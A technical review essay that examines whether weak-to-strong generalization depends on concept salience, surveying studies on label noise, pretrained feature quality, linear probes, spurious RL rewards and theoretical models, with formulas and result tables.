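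Label noise may also have done less damage on PatchCamelyon, leaving less for pretraining to prevent. The same paper reports that label noise lowers accuracy less on harder tasks. The researchers built three 20-class tasks of equal size from CIFAR-100, on which networks trained with correct labels scored 79.9%, 65.2% and 55.4%. Noise lowered accuracy most on the easiest task. If classes already overlap, mislabelling some examples changes the training data less. With correct labels, networks reached 87.7% accuracy on PatchCamelyon and 97.8% on cats and dogs, though their architectures differed.

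There was still some damage from label noise to prevent. In a separate benchmark, a ResNet-50's accuracy on PatchCamelyon fell from 82.1% to 75.7% as the noise rate rose from 10% to 23%. With random errors at the same rates, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.6%.

Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, found the same link between difficulty and robustness in medical images. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on all five of their datasets, then measured how well its features separated the classes in each. Separation was worst for DermNet, a set of skin photographs. They then trained small networks on 7,000 images from each dataset, with the labels grouped into three classes. DermNet gave the lowest scores with correct labels, and its scores fell the least when noise was added. Khanal and colleagues attributed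 the small drop to the low initial scores.

So a small drop in accuracy can mean that the features suit the task well or that they hardly suit it at all. To tell these apart, one needs the accuracy with correct labels too. (Fine-tuning on the five datasets also used their correct labels, so the separation scores don't show what the ImageNet network contained beforehand.)

In theory, a nine-class classifier should withstand symmetric label noise of up to almost 89%, but Khanal and colleagues' networks got worse well before that. The researchers suspect that training on wrong labels corrupts the features. Wrong labels could instead leave the features intact and spoil only the last layer, which turns features into predictions.

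### Wrong answers from good features

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, found a way to check. They trained networks on noisy labels, discarded the part that produces the answers, and trained a linear model on the remaining features using a small set of correct labels. They call the accuracy of this linear model on new examples the predictive power of the features. Formally, it is an expected loss, so lower values are better:

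$$
P_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\ell\big(f(x),\, L(h^{(j)}(x))\big)\big]
$$

Here $f(x)$ is the right answer, $h^{(j)}(x)$ contains the features from the network's $j$-th module, $L$ is the linear model, and $\ell$ measures the error.

The method gives striking results when the wrong labels are consistent. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues swapped labels between similar classes, such as deer and horse. On CIFAR-100, they moved labels to the next class on the list. The table shows accuracies for an 18-layer ResNet. DivideMix is a training method for noisy labels that treats examples with unreliable labels as unlabelled. The last column comes from a linear model on the DivideMix network's features, trained on 500 correct labels per class for CIFAR-10 and 50 for CIFAR-100:

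| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Ordinary training | DivideMix | Linear model on DivideMix features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 76.9 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 54.7 | 56.2 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 45.2 | 55.2 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 7.4 | 0.2 | 76.1 |

In the last row, the network gets almost every picture wrong, but a linear model on its features does nearly as well as a network trained on correct labels (77.1%). The network evidently learned to group the pictures correctly but gave almost every group the wrong label. The linear model needed only ten correct labels per class to reach 73.8%.

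Li and colleagues prove that features can survive in this way if the right and wrong labels depend on the same features. Suppose some function $h$ computes the features, and

$$
f(x) = f_r(h(x)), \qquad g(x) = g_r(h(x))
$$

where $g(x)$ is the wrong label and $f_r$ is linear. Learning to predict either label then requires learning $h$. Flipped labels meet this condition, because the wrong class depends only on the right one. The proof assumes that the network's modules train one after another, which is not how people normally train networks.

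A weak supervisor's errors may not meet the condition, for example if they depend on the length of the prompt.

### Networks whose features suit the errors

Li and colleagues expected features to survive noisy training best in networks whose architecture suits the right answer. To make this precise, they treat a network as a chain of modules and the right answer as a chain of steps, one for each module. The alignment between them is

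$$
\max_j \; M(f_j, N_j, \epsilon, \delta)
$$

where $M$ is the number of examples that module $N_j$ needs to learn step $f_j$ to within an error of $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. A low value means good alignment, since even the hardest step takes few examples. A network can be aligned with the errors in the same sense.

They tested this on graphs, which consist of points joined by lines, with a number attached to each point. The right answer was the largest number on any point. The wrong labels gave the largest number of lines meeting at any point instead. Three networks learned from a mixture of the two:

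- DeepSet takes no account of the lines, so it can't learn the errors as a rule.
- The max-max network combines information by taking the largest value, which suits the right answer.
- The max-sum network adds up information from neighbouring points, which suits counting lines.

At high noise rates, the DeepSet, max-max and max-sum networks all predicted poorly. Linear models trained on their features reduced the error about tenfold for DeepSet and a thousandfold for the max-max network. They hardly helped for the max-sum network, because noisy training had destroyed the information about the right answer in its features.

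The supplement to *How does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* also reports the predictive power of the networks' features before any training. The average error was 0.00005% for DeepSet, 0.8% for the max-max network and 54% for the max-sum network, so the network whose features would fail could be identified in advance. This is close to measuring salience, although the architecture, not pretraining, had made the right answer easy to read from the features.

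An experiment with pictures separates a network's ability to learn a concept from its preference for that concept. Li and colleagues coloured one pixel in each CIFAR-10 picture and made its position the right label. The wrong labels named the object in the picture. One network was an MLP, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The other was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for the same local patterns across the whole picture and so suits recognising objects. Both could learn the pixel's position perfectly from enough correct labels, but the MLP needed far fewer. After training with DivideMix, the accuracies were:

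| Wrong labels | MLP, own answers | MLP, linear model on features | CNN, own answers | CNN, linear model on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 75% | 45.6 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 14.2 | 98.7 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 100% | 10.1 | 99.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

When every label was wrong, the MLP's predictions were no better than guessing, but its features still contained the pixel's position. Those labels described only the objects, so the MLP probably kept the position from the picture. The CNN lost the position even when a quarter of the labels were correct.

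The object in the picture is the salient concept for the CNN, and in this experiment it is also the error. A strong student could have the same problem if pretraining made the supervisor's mistaken rule more prominent than the right one.

The predictive power of a network's features also indicated where specialised methods would help. DivideMix greatly improved the CNNs on ordinary CIFAR-10 but did little for the MLPs, whose features suit that task badly. With 20% uniform noise, a linear model on the MLP's features reached 38.6% accuracy, well below the 51.8% that the same type of network reached with ordinary training. However, measuring predictive power requires correct labels, which a weak supervisor can't provide.

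### Features in very wide networks

Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared features without using any labels. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each example's nearest neighbour in one set of features, $A$, and looks up how near that neighbour is in another set, $B$. If $r^B$ is its rank by distance in $B$ and there are $N$ examples, the imbalance is

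$$
\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\,\langle r^B \rangle
$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over examples. With 2,000 examples, an average rank of 1,000 gives an imbalance of 1, meaning that $A$ doesn't predict the neighbours in $B$ at all. An average rank of 20 gives 0.02. The measure can differ between the two directions, and the set that predicts the other better is the more informative one.

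Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits and small CNNs on CIFAR-10, and varied the width of both. As the networks became very wide, the imbalance between features learned from clean labels and from moderately noisy ones fell towards zero, but the ten final scores, one for each class, still differed a lot. Label noise therefore harmed these networks mainly in the last layer, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results for flipped labels.

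The result was different in narrower networks. Some noise made a network's features slightly more informative when it had too few parameters to fit all the labels, but noise made them less informative when it had just enough.

But the features of the very wide networks may have survived the noise because training hardly changed them. For the digits, features learned from clean labels became almost equivalent to those of a network with random weights, so noise had little learned structure to destroy. Random features can also serve for nearly any task if there are enough of them. Training on completely random labels did change the features, however, and made them worse for the real task than those of a network with random weights.

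The results from the wide networks are weak evidence that pretrained features would survive full fine-tuning, because pretrained networks have much more structure to lose, and fine-tuning on wrong answers changed the later layers of language models a lot. Information imbalance may also miss the loss of a single concept that affects few neighbours, because it compares whole sets of them.

### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

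If pretrained features help because of what they contain, making the pretraining worse should reduce the benefit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pretrained ResNet-50 networks with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. They replaced ImageNet class labels with random wrong ones and swapped captions between pictures in YFCC15M, a collection of captioned pictures. They then trained linear probes with correct labels on 14 other image datasets.

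On average, the probes did best on features from networks whose pretraining data had 5% or 10% noise, even though 5% noise had lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself from 80.0% to 79.2%. More noise made the probes worse.

This benefit disappeared when the test pictures came from a different source, for instance when a probe trained on sketches had to classify photographs. In those tests, accuracy fell steadily as pretraining noise increased, and even 5% noise lowered it.

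Chen and colleagues explain both results with the singular values of the features. They use two measures:

$$
\text{SVE} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{LSVR} = -\log p_1, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}
$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. SVE is high when the values are nearly equal, and LSVR is high when the largest one doesn't stand out. If four singular values change from 6, 2, 1 and 1 to 4, 2, 2 and 2, SVE rises from 1.09 to 1.33 and LSVR from 0.51 to 0.92.

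Pretraining noise flattened the singular values in this way. Chen and colleagues suggest that slightly flatter values give a probe more directions for telling classes apart, but that further flattening reflects memorised noise. They link the weaker first direction to worse performance on pictures from other sources. By the ridge formula, flatter singular values should also make a probe fit more random noise in the task's own labels. When Chen and colleagues also added noise to the CIFAR labels, they saw a pattern similar to that with clean labels, but they weren't testing this prediction.

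The strength of the prominent feature directions may be the wrong thing to measure. *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* (2026) reports that even mild pretraining noise rotates these directions while hardly weakening them. For example, a direction that separated dogs from cats might come to partly reflect the background while its singular value stays the same. A model can therefore keep the same gap between prominent and minor directions and still become less suited to the task.

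Full fine-tuning can apparently repair much of this damage. The supplement to *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* gives results for ImageNet networks adapted to sketches and tested on sketches, clip art, paintings and photographs. With full fine-tuning, average accuracy was 40.4% after clean pretraining and 40.2% after pretraining with 20% noise. When the network was frozen and a small module was trained on top using part of the paper's method, the averages were 43.5% and 40.9%.

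After clean pretraining, however, the fully fine-tuned network was more accurate than the frozen one on sketches (65% versus 57%) but much less accurate on photographs (31% versus 48%), which is a usual drawback of fine-tuning.

In *Catastrophic Inheritance in Medical Models*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) pretrained on ImageNet with up to 30% noise and trained probes on chest X-rays, skin photographs and Camelyon17, another set of lymph-node slides. They report that pretraining noise degraded the features for these medical tasks too, and reduced the features' skewness and kurtosis, which are high when a feature stays near its average for most pictures and takes extreme values for a few.

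If errors in ImageNet's labels can make features less useful for tissue slides, then correct labels must help make them useful. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the PatchCamelyon result, that ImageNet features contain nothing useful for that task. The features may contain some of the relevant information, but not prominently enough to protect against wrong labels.

These studies changed the pretraining and kept the task the same, as a test of salience should, but wrong pretraining labels affect many features at once. A direct test would make one concept more or less salient, measure its salience before training, and then train on the same wrong labels each time. Among the studies in this section, only the comparison of graph networks comes close, and those networks had no pretraining.

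Even a good measurement might not settle how easily labels can bring a concept out, as BERT's difficulty with rare classes suggests.

### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so wrong rewards are analogous to wrong labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards and about 24 with rewards for matching a wrong answer.

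Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of writing Python code as it reasons, even when it can't run the code. Answers with code were more often correct, and their share rose from about 65% to over 90% during training. The researchers attribute this rise to the training algorithm's limit on how far each update can change an answer's probability. With random rewards, that limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which lacked a similarly useful habit, gained little or nothing.

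This looks like an extreme case of salience, in which pretraining supplies the ability and almost any training signal brings it out. But the ability may have been partly memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word more than half the time, compared with about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after the model's release, it completed none. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, correct rewards improved Qwen's accuracy but random rewards did not.

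## The claim that weak-to-strong gains depend on concept salience

Burns and colleagues' intuition is that weak-to-strong training might work when the concept behind the labels is already salient inside the strong model. They don't define the word, and they list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open problem. The definition matters because their plan for aligning superhuman models assumes that some useful concept, such as honesty, will be natural enough to those models for weak supervision to bring it out.

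The claim is circular under the easiest definition of salience, which counts a concept as salient whenever labels bring it out easily. Salience would then explain why a student learned sentiment from weak labels, but the evidence that sentiment was salient would be that the student learned it, so no experiment could contradict the claim. To test the claim, researchers must be able to measure salience before the student is trained on the weak labels, and the measure must allow for a student failing to learn a concept that scores high.

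Burns and colleagues' paper suggests some measures of salience without settling on one. A salient concept might be one that a model can apply after a short prompt, or one that a linear probe can read from the model's features. Elsewhere they suggest that eliciting a salient concept shouldn't require changing the model much. These measures could give different results for the same concept.

### Prompts, extra text and probes

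A model that already represents a task prominently should need very few examples of it. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of their language tasks with few-shot prompting, which puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With five correctly labelled examples, most models did badly, but the largest came close to the performance of full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. This is consistent with their finding that the largest students also had the highest PGR on language tasks.

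Accuracy was lower when a weak supervisor provided the five labels, and it rose with the supervisor's quality. Even so, the largest students did about as well with five weak labels in a prompt as with plain fine-tuning on thousands of them, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning with the confidence term still generally did better than prompting. Five labels, some possibly wrong, can hardly teach a model what a valid excuse or a correct science answer is, so most of that knowledge must come from pretraining.

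The salience may have come directly from pretraining, though, since the pretraining data very likely included simple science questions much like those in the SciQ dataset, along with their answers. The researchers call this pretraining leakage and suspect that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to elicit.

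A better test is to make a concept more salient and then check whether the student gains more. Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modelling, where plain training had worked worst. Before using the weak labels, they trained the student to predict the text of the dataset's conversations, including both good and bad answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. Earlier research had found that a language model trained this way on online reviews learns a prominent representation of sentiment, and they hoped the same would happen with answer quality.

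The extra training raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points on a task where it had usually been about 10%. Combined with stopping at the step that did best on the true labels, it brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%. The extra training also improved models trained on correct labels, so the researchers calculated the PGR against this higher ceiling. The benefit persisted when they gave the supervisors the same extra training.

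This is the paper's most direct evidence for salience, but nobody measured salience before and after the student trained on the text. The training may have made answer quality more prominent, or only made the student better at reading chat transcripts. Some of the answers may also have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned from them what good answers look like. Using only answers from weaker models would remove that possibility, but Burns and colleagues leave this to future work.

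They did measure something like salience with linear probes, on the last-layer features of the strong model. The results, averaged over a subset of the language tasks, were:

| Training before the final step | Final step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Linear probe on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Linear probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Pretraining only | Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

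A probe on the pretrained model fell 10 points short of full fine-tuning, so a linear boundary in those features doesn't fully capture most of the tasks. A new probe, trained after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, closed 60% of that gap. It also did noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own predictions. Li and colleagues found something similar in networks whose features stayed good while their predictions went wrong.

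Training on weak labels improves the features, which is unsurprising because most of the labels are correct. But if this training also makes the concept more salient, measuring salience in the pretrained model can miss part of what matters, and measuring it afterwards is too late to predict whether the labels will work. The researchers suggest using weak labels to make a concept easier to read and then applying simple probe-based methods, although the probe that reached 78% needed correct labels.

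Weak-to-strong gains don't require improving the features. When Burns and colleagues froze both models and trained only probes, students still beat their supervisors in much the same pattern, though accuracies were lower than with fine-tuning.

### Students that had never seen a class label

Images offer a way around pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, the old image classifier, to label 40,000 ImageNet photographs. They then trained linear probes on the frozen features of two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels at all. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time on the 10,000 test photographs, and the probes scored as follows:

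| Student's features | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet, although their pretraining used no class labels. If salience explains this, a concept can become salient without labels, just because the images fall into natural groups.

The two students also show why the claim is hard to test. The classes are more salient in the ViT-B/8 network, as measured by the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels. That network gained 7.6 points over AlexNet, compared with 4.1 for the other student, but it recovered a smaller share of its gap (a lower PGR). The result therefore supports the claim if success means accuracy, but contradicts it if success means PGR. Two networks are too few to decide anything, and the researchers trained one probe for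 20 epochs and the other for 5, but the problem is general. The score on correct labels is both the measure of salience and the ceiling in the PGR formula, so a higher score makes a high PGR harder to reach.

### Errors that the student's main features cannot express

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace the vague idea of salience with a computable quantity. They treat training as linear regression on fixed features. Each model has principal features, which vary consistently enough to be detected from a reasonable number of examples, and a remainder that behaves like noise. Only what a model learns through its principal features carries over to new inputs.

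Let $y$ be the list of correct labels for the $n$ examples on which the student trains. The matrix $P_w$ turns any list of labels into the part that the weak supervisor's principal features can reproduce, and $P_s$ does the same for the strong student. Both work like ridge regression, keeping a fraction $v/(v+b)$ of the component along each direction. The main theorem compares a student trained on weak labels with the same student trained on correct ones. The average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

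$$
\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|P_s\,(I-P_w)\,y\big\|^2
$$

The factor $I-P_w$ keeps the part of the correct labels that the supervisor can't reproduce, which causes its errors. $P_s$ then keeps only what the student's principal features can express. This part makes the student less accurate, while errors that those features can't express have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose that the right answer $y$ for each input is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor has one useful feature, which mixes the answer with unrelated noise $\zeta$ of the same variance:

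$$
\sqrt{0.8}\;y + \sqrt{0.2}\;\zeta
$$

The student's useful feature is $y$ itself. Both models also have a very large number of faint features that contain only noise. After training on correct labels, the supervisor predicts

$$
0.8\,y + 0.4\,\zeta
$$

which differs from the right answer by $-0.2\,y + 0.4\,\zeta$. Its average squared error is therefore $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2$. The student trains on these predictions. It has a prominent feature for $y$ and none for $\zeta$, so on new inputs it predicts about $0.8\,y$, and its squared error is only 0.04. The last 0.04 remains because the labels understate $y$ by a fifth.

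In general, a supervisor error of $\varepsilon$ becomes a student error of $\varepsilon^2$ in this example, the same relation as in Medvedev and colleagues' random feature networks. Unlike those networks, this student doesn't have to stop training early. It has so many faint features that it can fit every weak label in the training set almost exactly, including the $\zeta$ part. Those features take new random values on a new input, so the memorised noise contributes almost nothing. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. A student can apparently agree with its supervisor on every training example and still be right more often on the test set. Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case, because it only allows a student to correct errors by failing to fit them.

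### Salience relative to the supervisor's errors

In the toy case the right answer is prominent in the student and the supervisor's noise isn't, so either fact could be responsible for the gain. A small extension separates them. Give the student a feature for $\zeta$ too, and suppose that training fits a fraction $f_y$ of the labels' $y$ component and a fraction $f_\zeta$ of their $\zeta$ component. The student then predicts $0.8 f_y\,y + 0.4 f_\zeta\,\zeta$. If both quantities follow a normal distribution and the task is only to say whether $y$ is positive, the student's error rate is

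$$
\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{0.5\,f_\zeta}{f_y}\right)
$$

The supervisor is wrong 14.8% of the time. The student does better or worse depending on the two fractions:

| Share of $y$ fitted | Share of $\zeta$ fitted | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 25.0% |

A student's gain over its supervisor depends only on the ratio of the right concept's prominence to that of the supervisor's noise. Even if the concept is as prominent as it could be, the student gains nothing when the noise is equally prominent, and a student that fits the noise more readily than the concept ends up worse than its supervisor. The usual measure of salience, the accuracy of a probe trained on plenty of correct labels, would be 100% in every row and so would rate all five students as equal.

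This suggests two versions of the claim. In the absolute version, a student succeeds if the right concept is prominent in its features. In the relative version, the concept must be more prominent than whatever would reproduce the supervisor's errors. Absolute salience isn't enough, but it still matters when data are scarce, because a faint concept is hard to tell apart from chance patterns.

If the gains depend on how salient the concept is relative to other features, that would explain why they vanished when Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's label to each prompt, since the model could read the label more easily than the concept. They call the corresponding risk with human supervisors imitation saliency, because a future model may represent what a person would say as prominently as what is true.

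A student can outperform its supervisor even when the supervisor's features are good enough for the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognising a car's brand, which one model might do from the logo and another from the car's shape. If the supervisor uses shape and learned from a limited number of noisy labels, its mistakes depend on details of shape. For a student that uses the logo, those mistakes are close to random, and with enough examples they average out.

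In their analysis, the supervisor uses $d_w$ feature directions and learns from $n$ labels, so the part of its error that comes from noise is proportional to $d_w/n$. The student uses $d_s$ directions, of which the equivalent of $d_{sw}$ overlap with the supervisor's, and learns from $N$ weak labels. Its error from the same noise is proportional to

$$
\frac{d_{sw}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_{sw}}{n}
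$$

With $d_w = 100$, $d_s = 50$, $N = 5{,}000$ and an overlap of 20, this comes to $20.8/n$, about a fifth of the supervisor's $100/n$. With an overlap of 50, it is $50.5/n$. The student copies the noise in the directions it shares with its supervisor and removes nearly all the rest. Differences in how well the two models can represent the brand have almost no effect on this.

### A predictor that uses no labels

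Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman derive from their theorem a measure of how well a supervisor suits a student. The theorem depends on the correct labels $y$, so they remove $y$ and calculate the largest factor by which $P_s(I-P_w)$ could multiply the length of any list of labels. This factor is close to 0 if the supervisor can express everything the student can, and close to 1 if the student can express some labelling that the supervisor cannot express at all. A higher value should mean a less accurate student.

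They tested this by keeping one strong student and changing its supervisor:

- MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, learned to predict chemical properties from 150 small transformers.
- NV-Embed-v2, which turns a text into a single vector, learned two kinds of moral judgement from 22 other models of that type.
- Qwen-7B learned from 28 smaller language models to answer science questions, classify product reviews and answer questions about a passage. Here the researchers fine-tuned the whole student.

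The last two experiments involve 52 language models in total. In all three experiments, the student's error rose with the measure, with strong rank correlations. The measure also captured differences that size didn't. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the number of features predicted the student's performance poorly, while the measure still predicted it well.

For Qwen-7B, the researchers had to choose how to approximate the principal features and how much regularisation to assume. They tried several settings for each dataset and reported the best. Picking the best settings requires knowing the students' errors, and therefore the correct labels, so the predictor wasn't really label-free. But picking the best settings doesn't seem to have created the result, because even the worst ones gave a correlation of about 0.6.

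The result is good evidence that the two models' features jointly shape the outcome, but weaker evidence that salience in the student explains why it outperforms its supervisor. Each experiment varied how much of the student's feature space the supervisor covered but kept the student the same, so the prominence of the right concept in the student's features never changed. The measure also ignores the labels, so it can't be used to identify the right concept. The researchers predicted the student's error rather than its gain over the supervisor, and a better supervisor will usually produce a better student under any theory.

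### Checkpoints from the course of pretraining

Yao and colleagues varied the student instead. They trained each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, on labels from a fixed weak supervisor, such as the 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. The tasks were to judge which of two answers was more harmless or more helpful. Training used one pass through 4,000 weakly labelled examples per task.

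Pythia's first 15 or so checkpoints did worse than their supervisor, and after later ones had overtaken it, accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. To find out what had changed, Yao and colleagues trained a linear probe with correct labels on the last layer of each checkpoint and compared its accuracy with the student's. For the first 50 checkpoints, the table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. It also gives the figure for evaluation loss, a standard measure of how well a checkpoint predicts text:

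| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

An $R^2$ of 0.90 looks like strong support for the salience claim, and it does answer the circularity objection, because the probe accuracy comes from the checkpoint before any weak labels. But part of the correlation follows from the design. The paper's main text describes the students as linear heads on frozen features. The probes are also linear classifiers on frozen features of the same checkpoint, for the same kind of data, so the two numbers differ mainly in who supplied the labels. A checkpoint with useless features must do badly on both. (An appendix speaks of fine-tuning the students, and if that means all their weights, the overlap is less direct.)

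The choice of checkpoints also helps produce the correlation. The first 50 start with models that have hardly learned any language, and vocabulary, grammar and factual knowledge all improve across them along with probe accuracy. Yao and colleagues include evaluation loss to address this, and probe accuracy is a better predictor than loss in three of the four settings. In the fourth, OLMo on helpfulness, the two predict equally well. They report the two correlations separately, so it's unclear how much the probe adds once the loss is known. Comparing checkpoints with similar loss but different probe accuracy would be more informative.

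For OLMo's harmlessness result, the $R^2$ of 0.56 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75, but the rank correlation is only 0.39. This gap often means a few extreme points, here probably the very poor early checkpoints, produce much of the fit. Among checkpoints that are at least competent, the probe may be of little use for predicting which will make the best student.

### Changing salience directly in simulations

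A direct test would make one concept more or less prominent and leave everything else alone. Yao and colleagues do this in the simplified model behind their theory. The inputs are random vectors with covariance

$$
\Sigma = I + \lambda\,v v^\top
$$

so they vary equally in all directions except $v$, along which there is extra variance $\lambda$. The right answer depends on a direction $v_*$, and $\rho = |v^\top v_*|$ is the alignment between the two. The student starts at pretraining's estimate of $v$, so salience splits into prominence, $\lambda$, and relevance, $\rho$.

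The student needed both $\lambda$ and $\rho$ to be large enough. When $\rho$ was 0.1, it failed however large $\lambda$ became. When $\lambda$ was 0.05, it failed at every value of $\rho$, because pretraining couldn't find the direction. In theory, finding it requires $\lambda > 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of pretraining examples per dimension. The main simulations used 10,000 examples in 200 dimensions, which puts the threshold at about 0.14. Above that threshold, error fell smoothly as $\rho$ rose, and the student eventually beat its supervisor. A better supervisor also helped, but a badly pretrained student still failed.

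The line between success and failure isn't sharp. In one simulation, a student with $\rho = 0.4$ started further from the right answer than its supervisor but still overtook the supervisor with a suitable learning rate.

Unlike the experiments on language models, these simulations vary only salience. But they build in the link between salience and success. The student starts at the prominent direction, so raising $\rho$ starts it closer to the answer. At $\rho = 1$, it is practically there before it sees a label, and training only has to avoid moving it away. The simulations can show that salience would be enough in principle, but real pretrained models might succeed for other reasons.

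*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes a smaller head start. The student starts with an $s$-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but not with the direction itself. This is closer to the idea that a few hints bring out something the model has already learned. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the right one, while a random direction within the subspace has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{s}$. In the paper's simulation, $d = 1{,}024$ and $s = 128$, which gives overlaps of 0.03 and 0.09, so the student begins with a weak but useful signal.

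Awano and Suzuki prove that, up to logarithmic factors, about $s^{3/2}$ training steps can then be enough to find the direction, whatever the value of $d$. In the simulation, neurons with a suitable start reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. The same network trained in the ordinary way on correct labels had not reached that alignment after 20 million steps. This isn't a fair comparison of weak and correct labels, though, because only the weakly supervised student had the advantages of drawing 90% of its inputs from the known subspace and training on a transformed version of its supervisor's output.

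They also suggest why training on conversation text helped Burns and colleagues' reward models. It may have concentrated the student's inputs on the subspace that matters for the task. They add that the same training might pull the features towards that subspace and damage them for other tasks. Both ideas are plausible, but the simulations used only synthetic data.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect the student to do the task better than its supervisor, which is the part of the salience claim that most needs explaining. Knowing the right subspace lets the student learn quickly from imperfect labels, but the theorem guarantees that it finds the right direction only to within the supervisor's level of error. When Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its supervisor, they mean that it learns the task and keeps other abilities that the supervisor never had.
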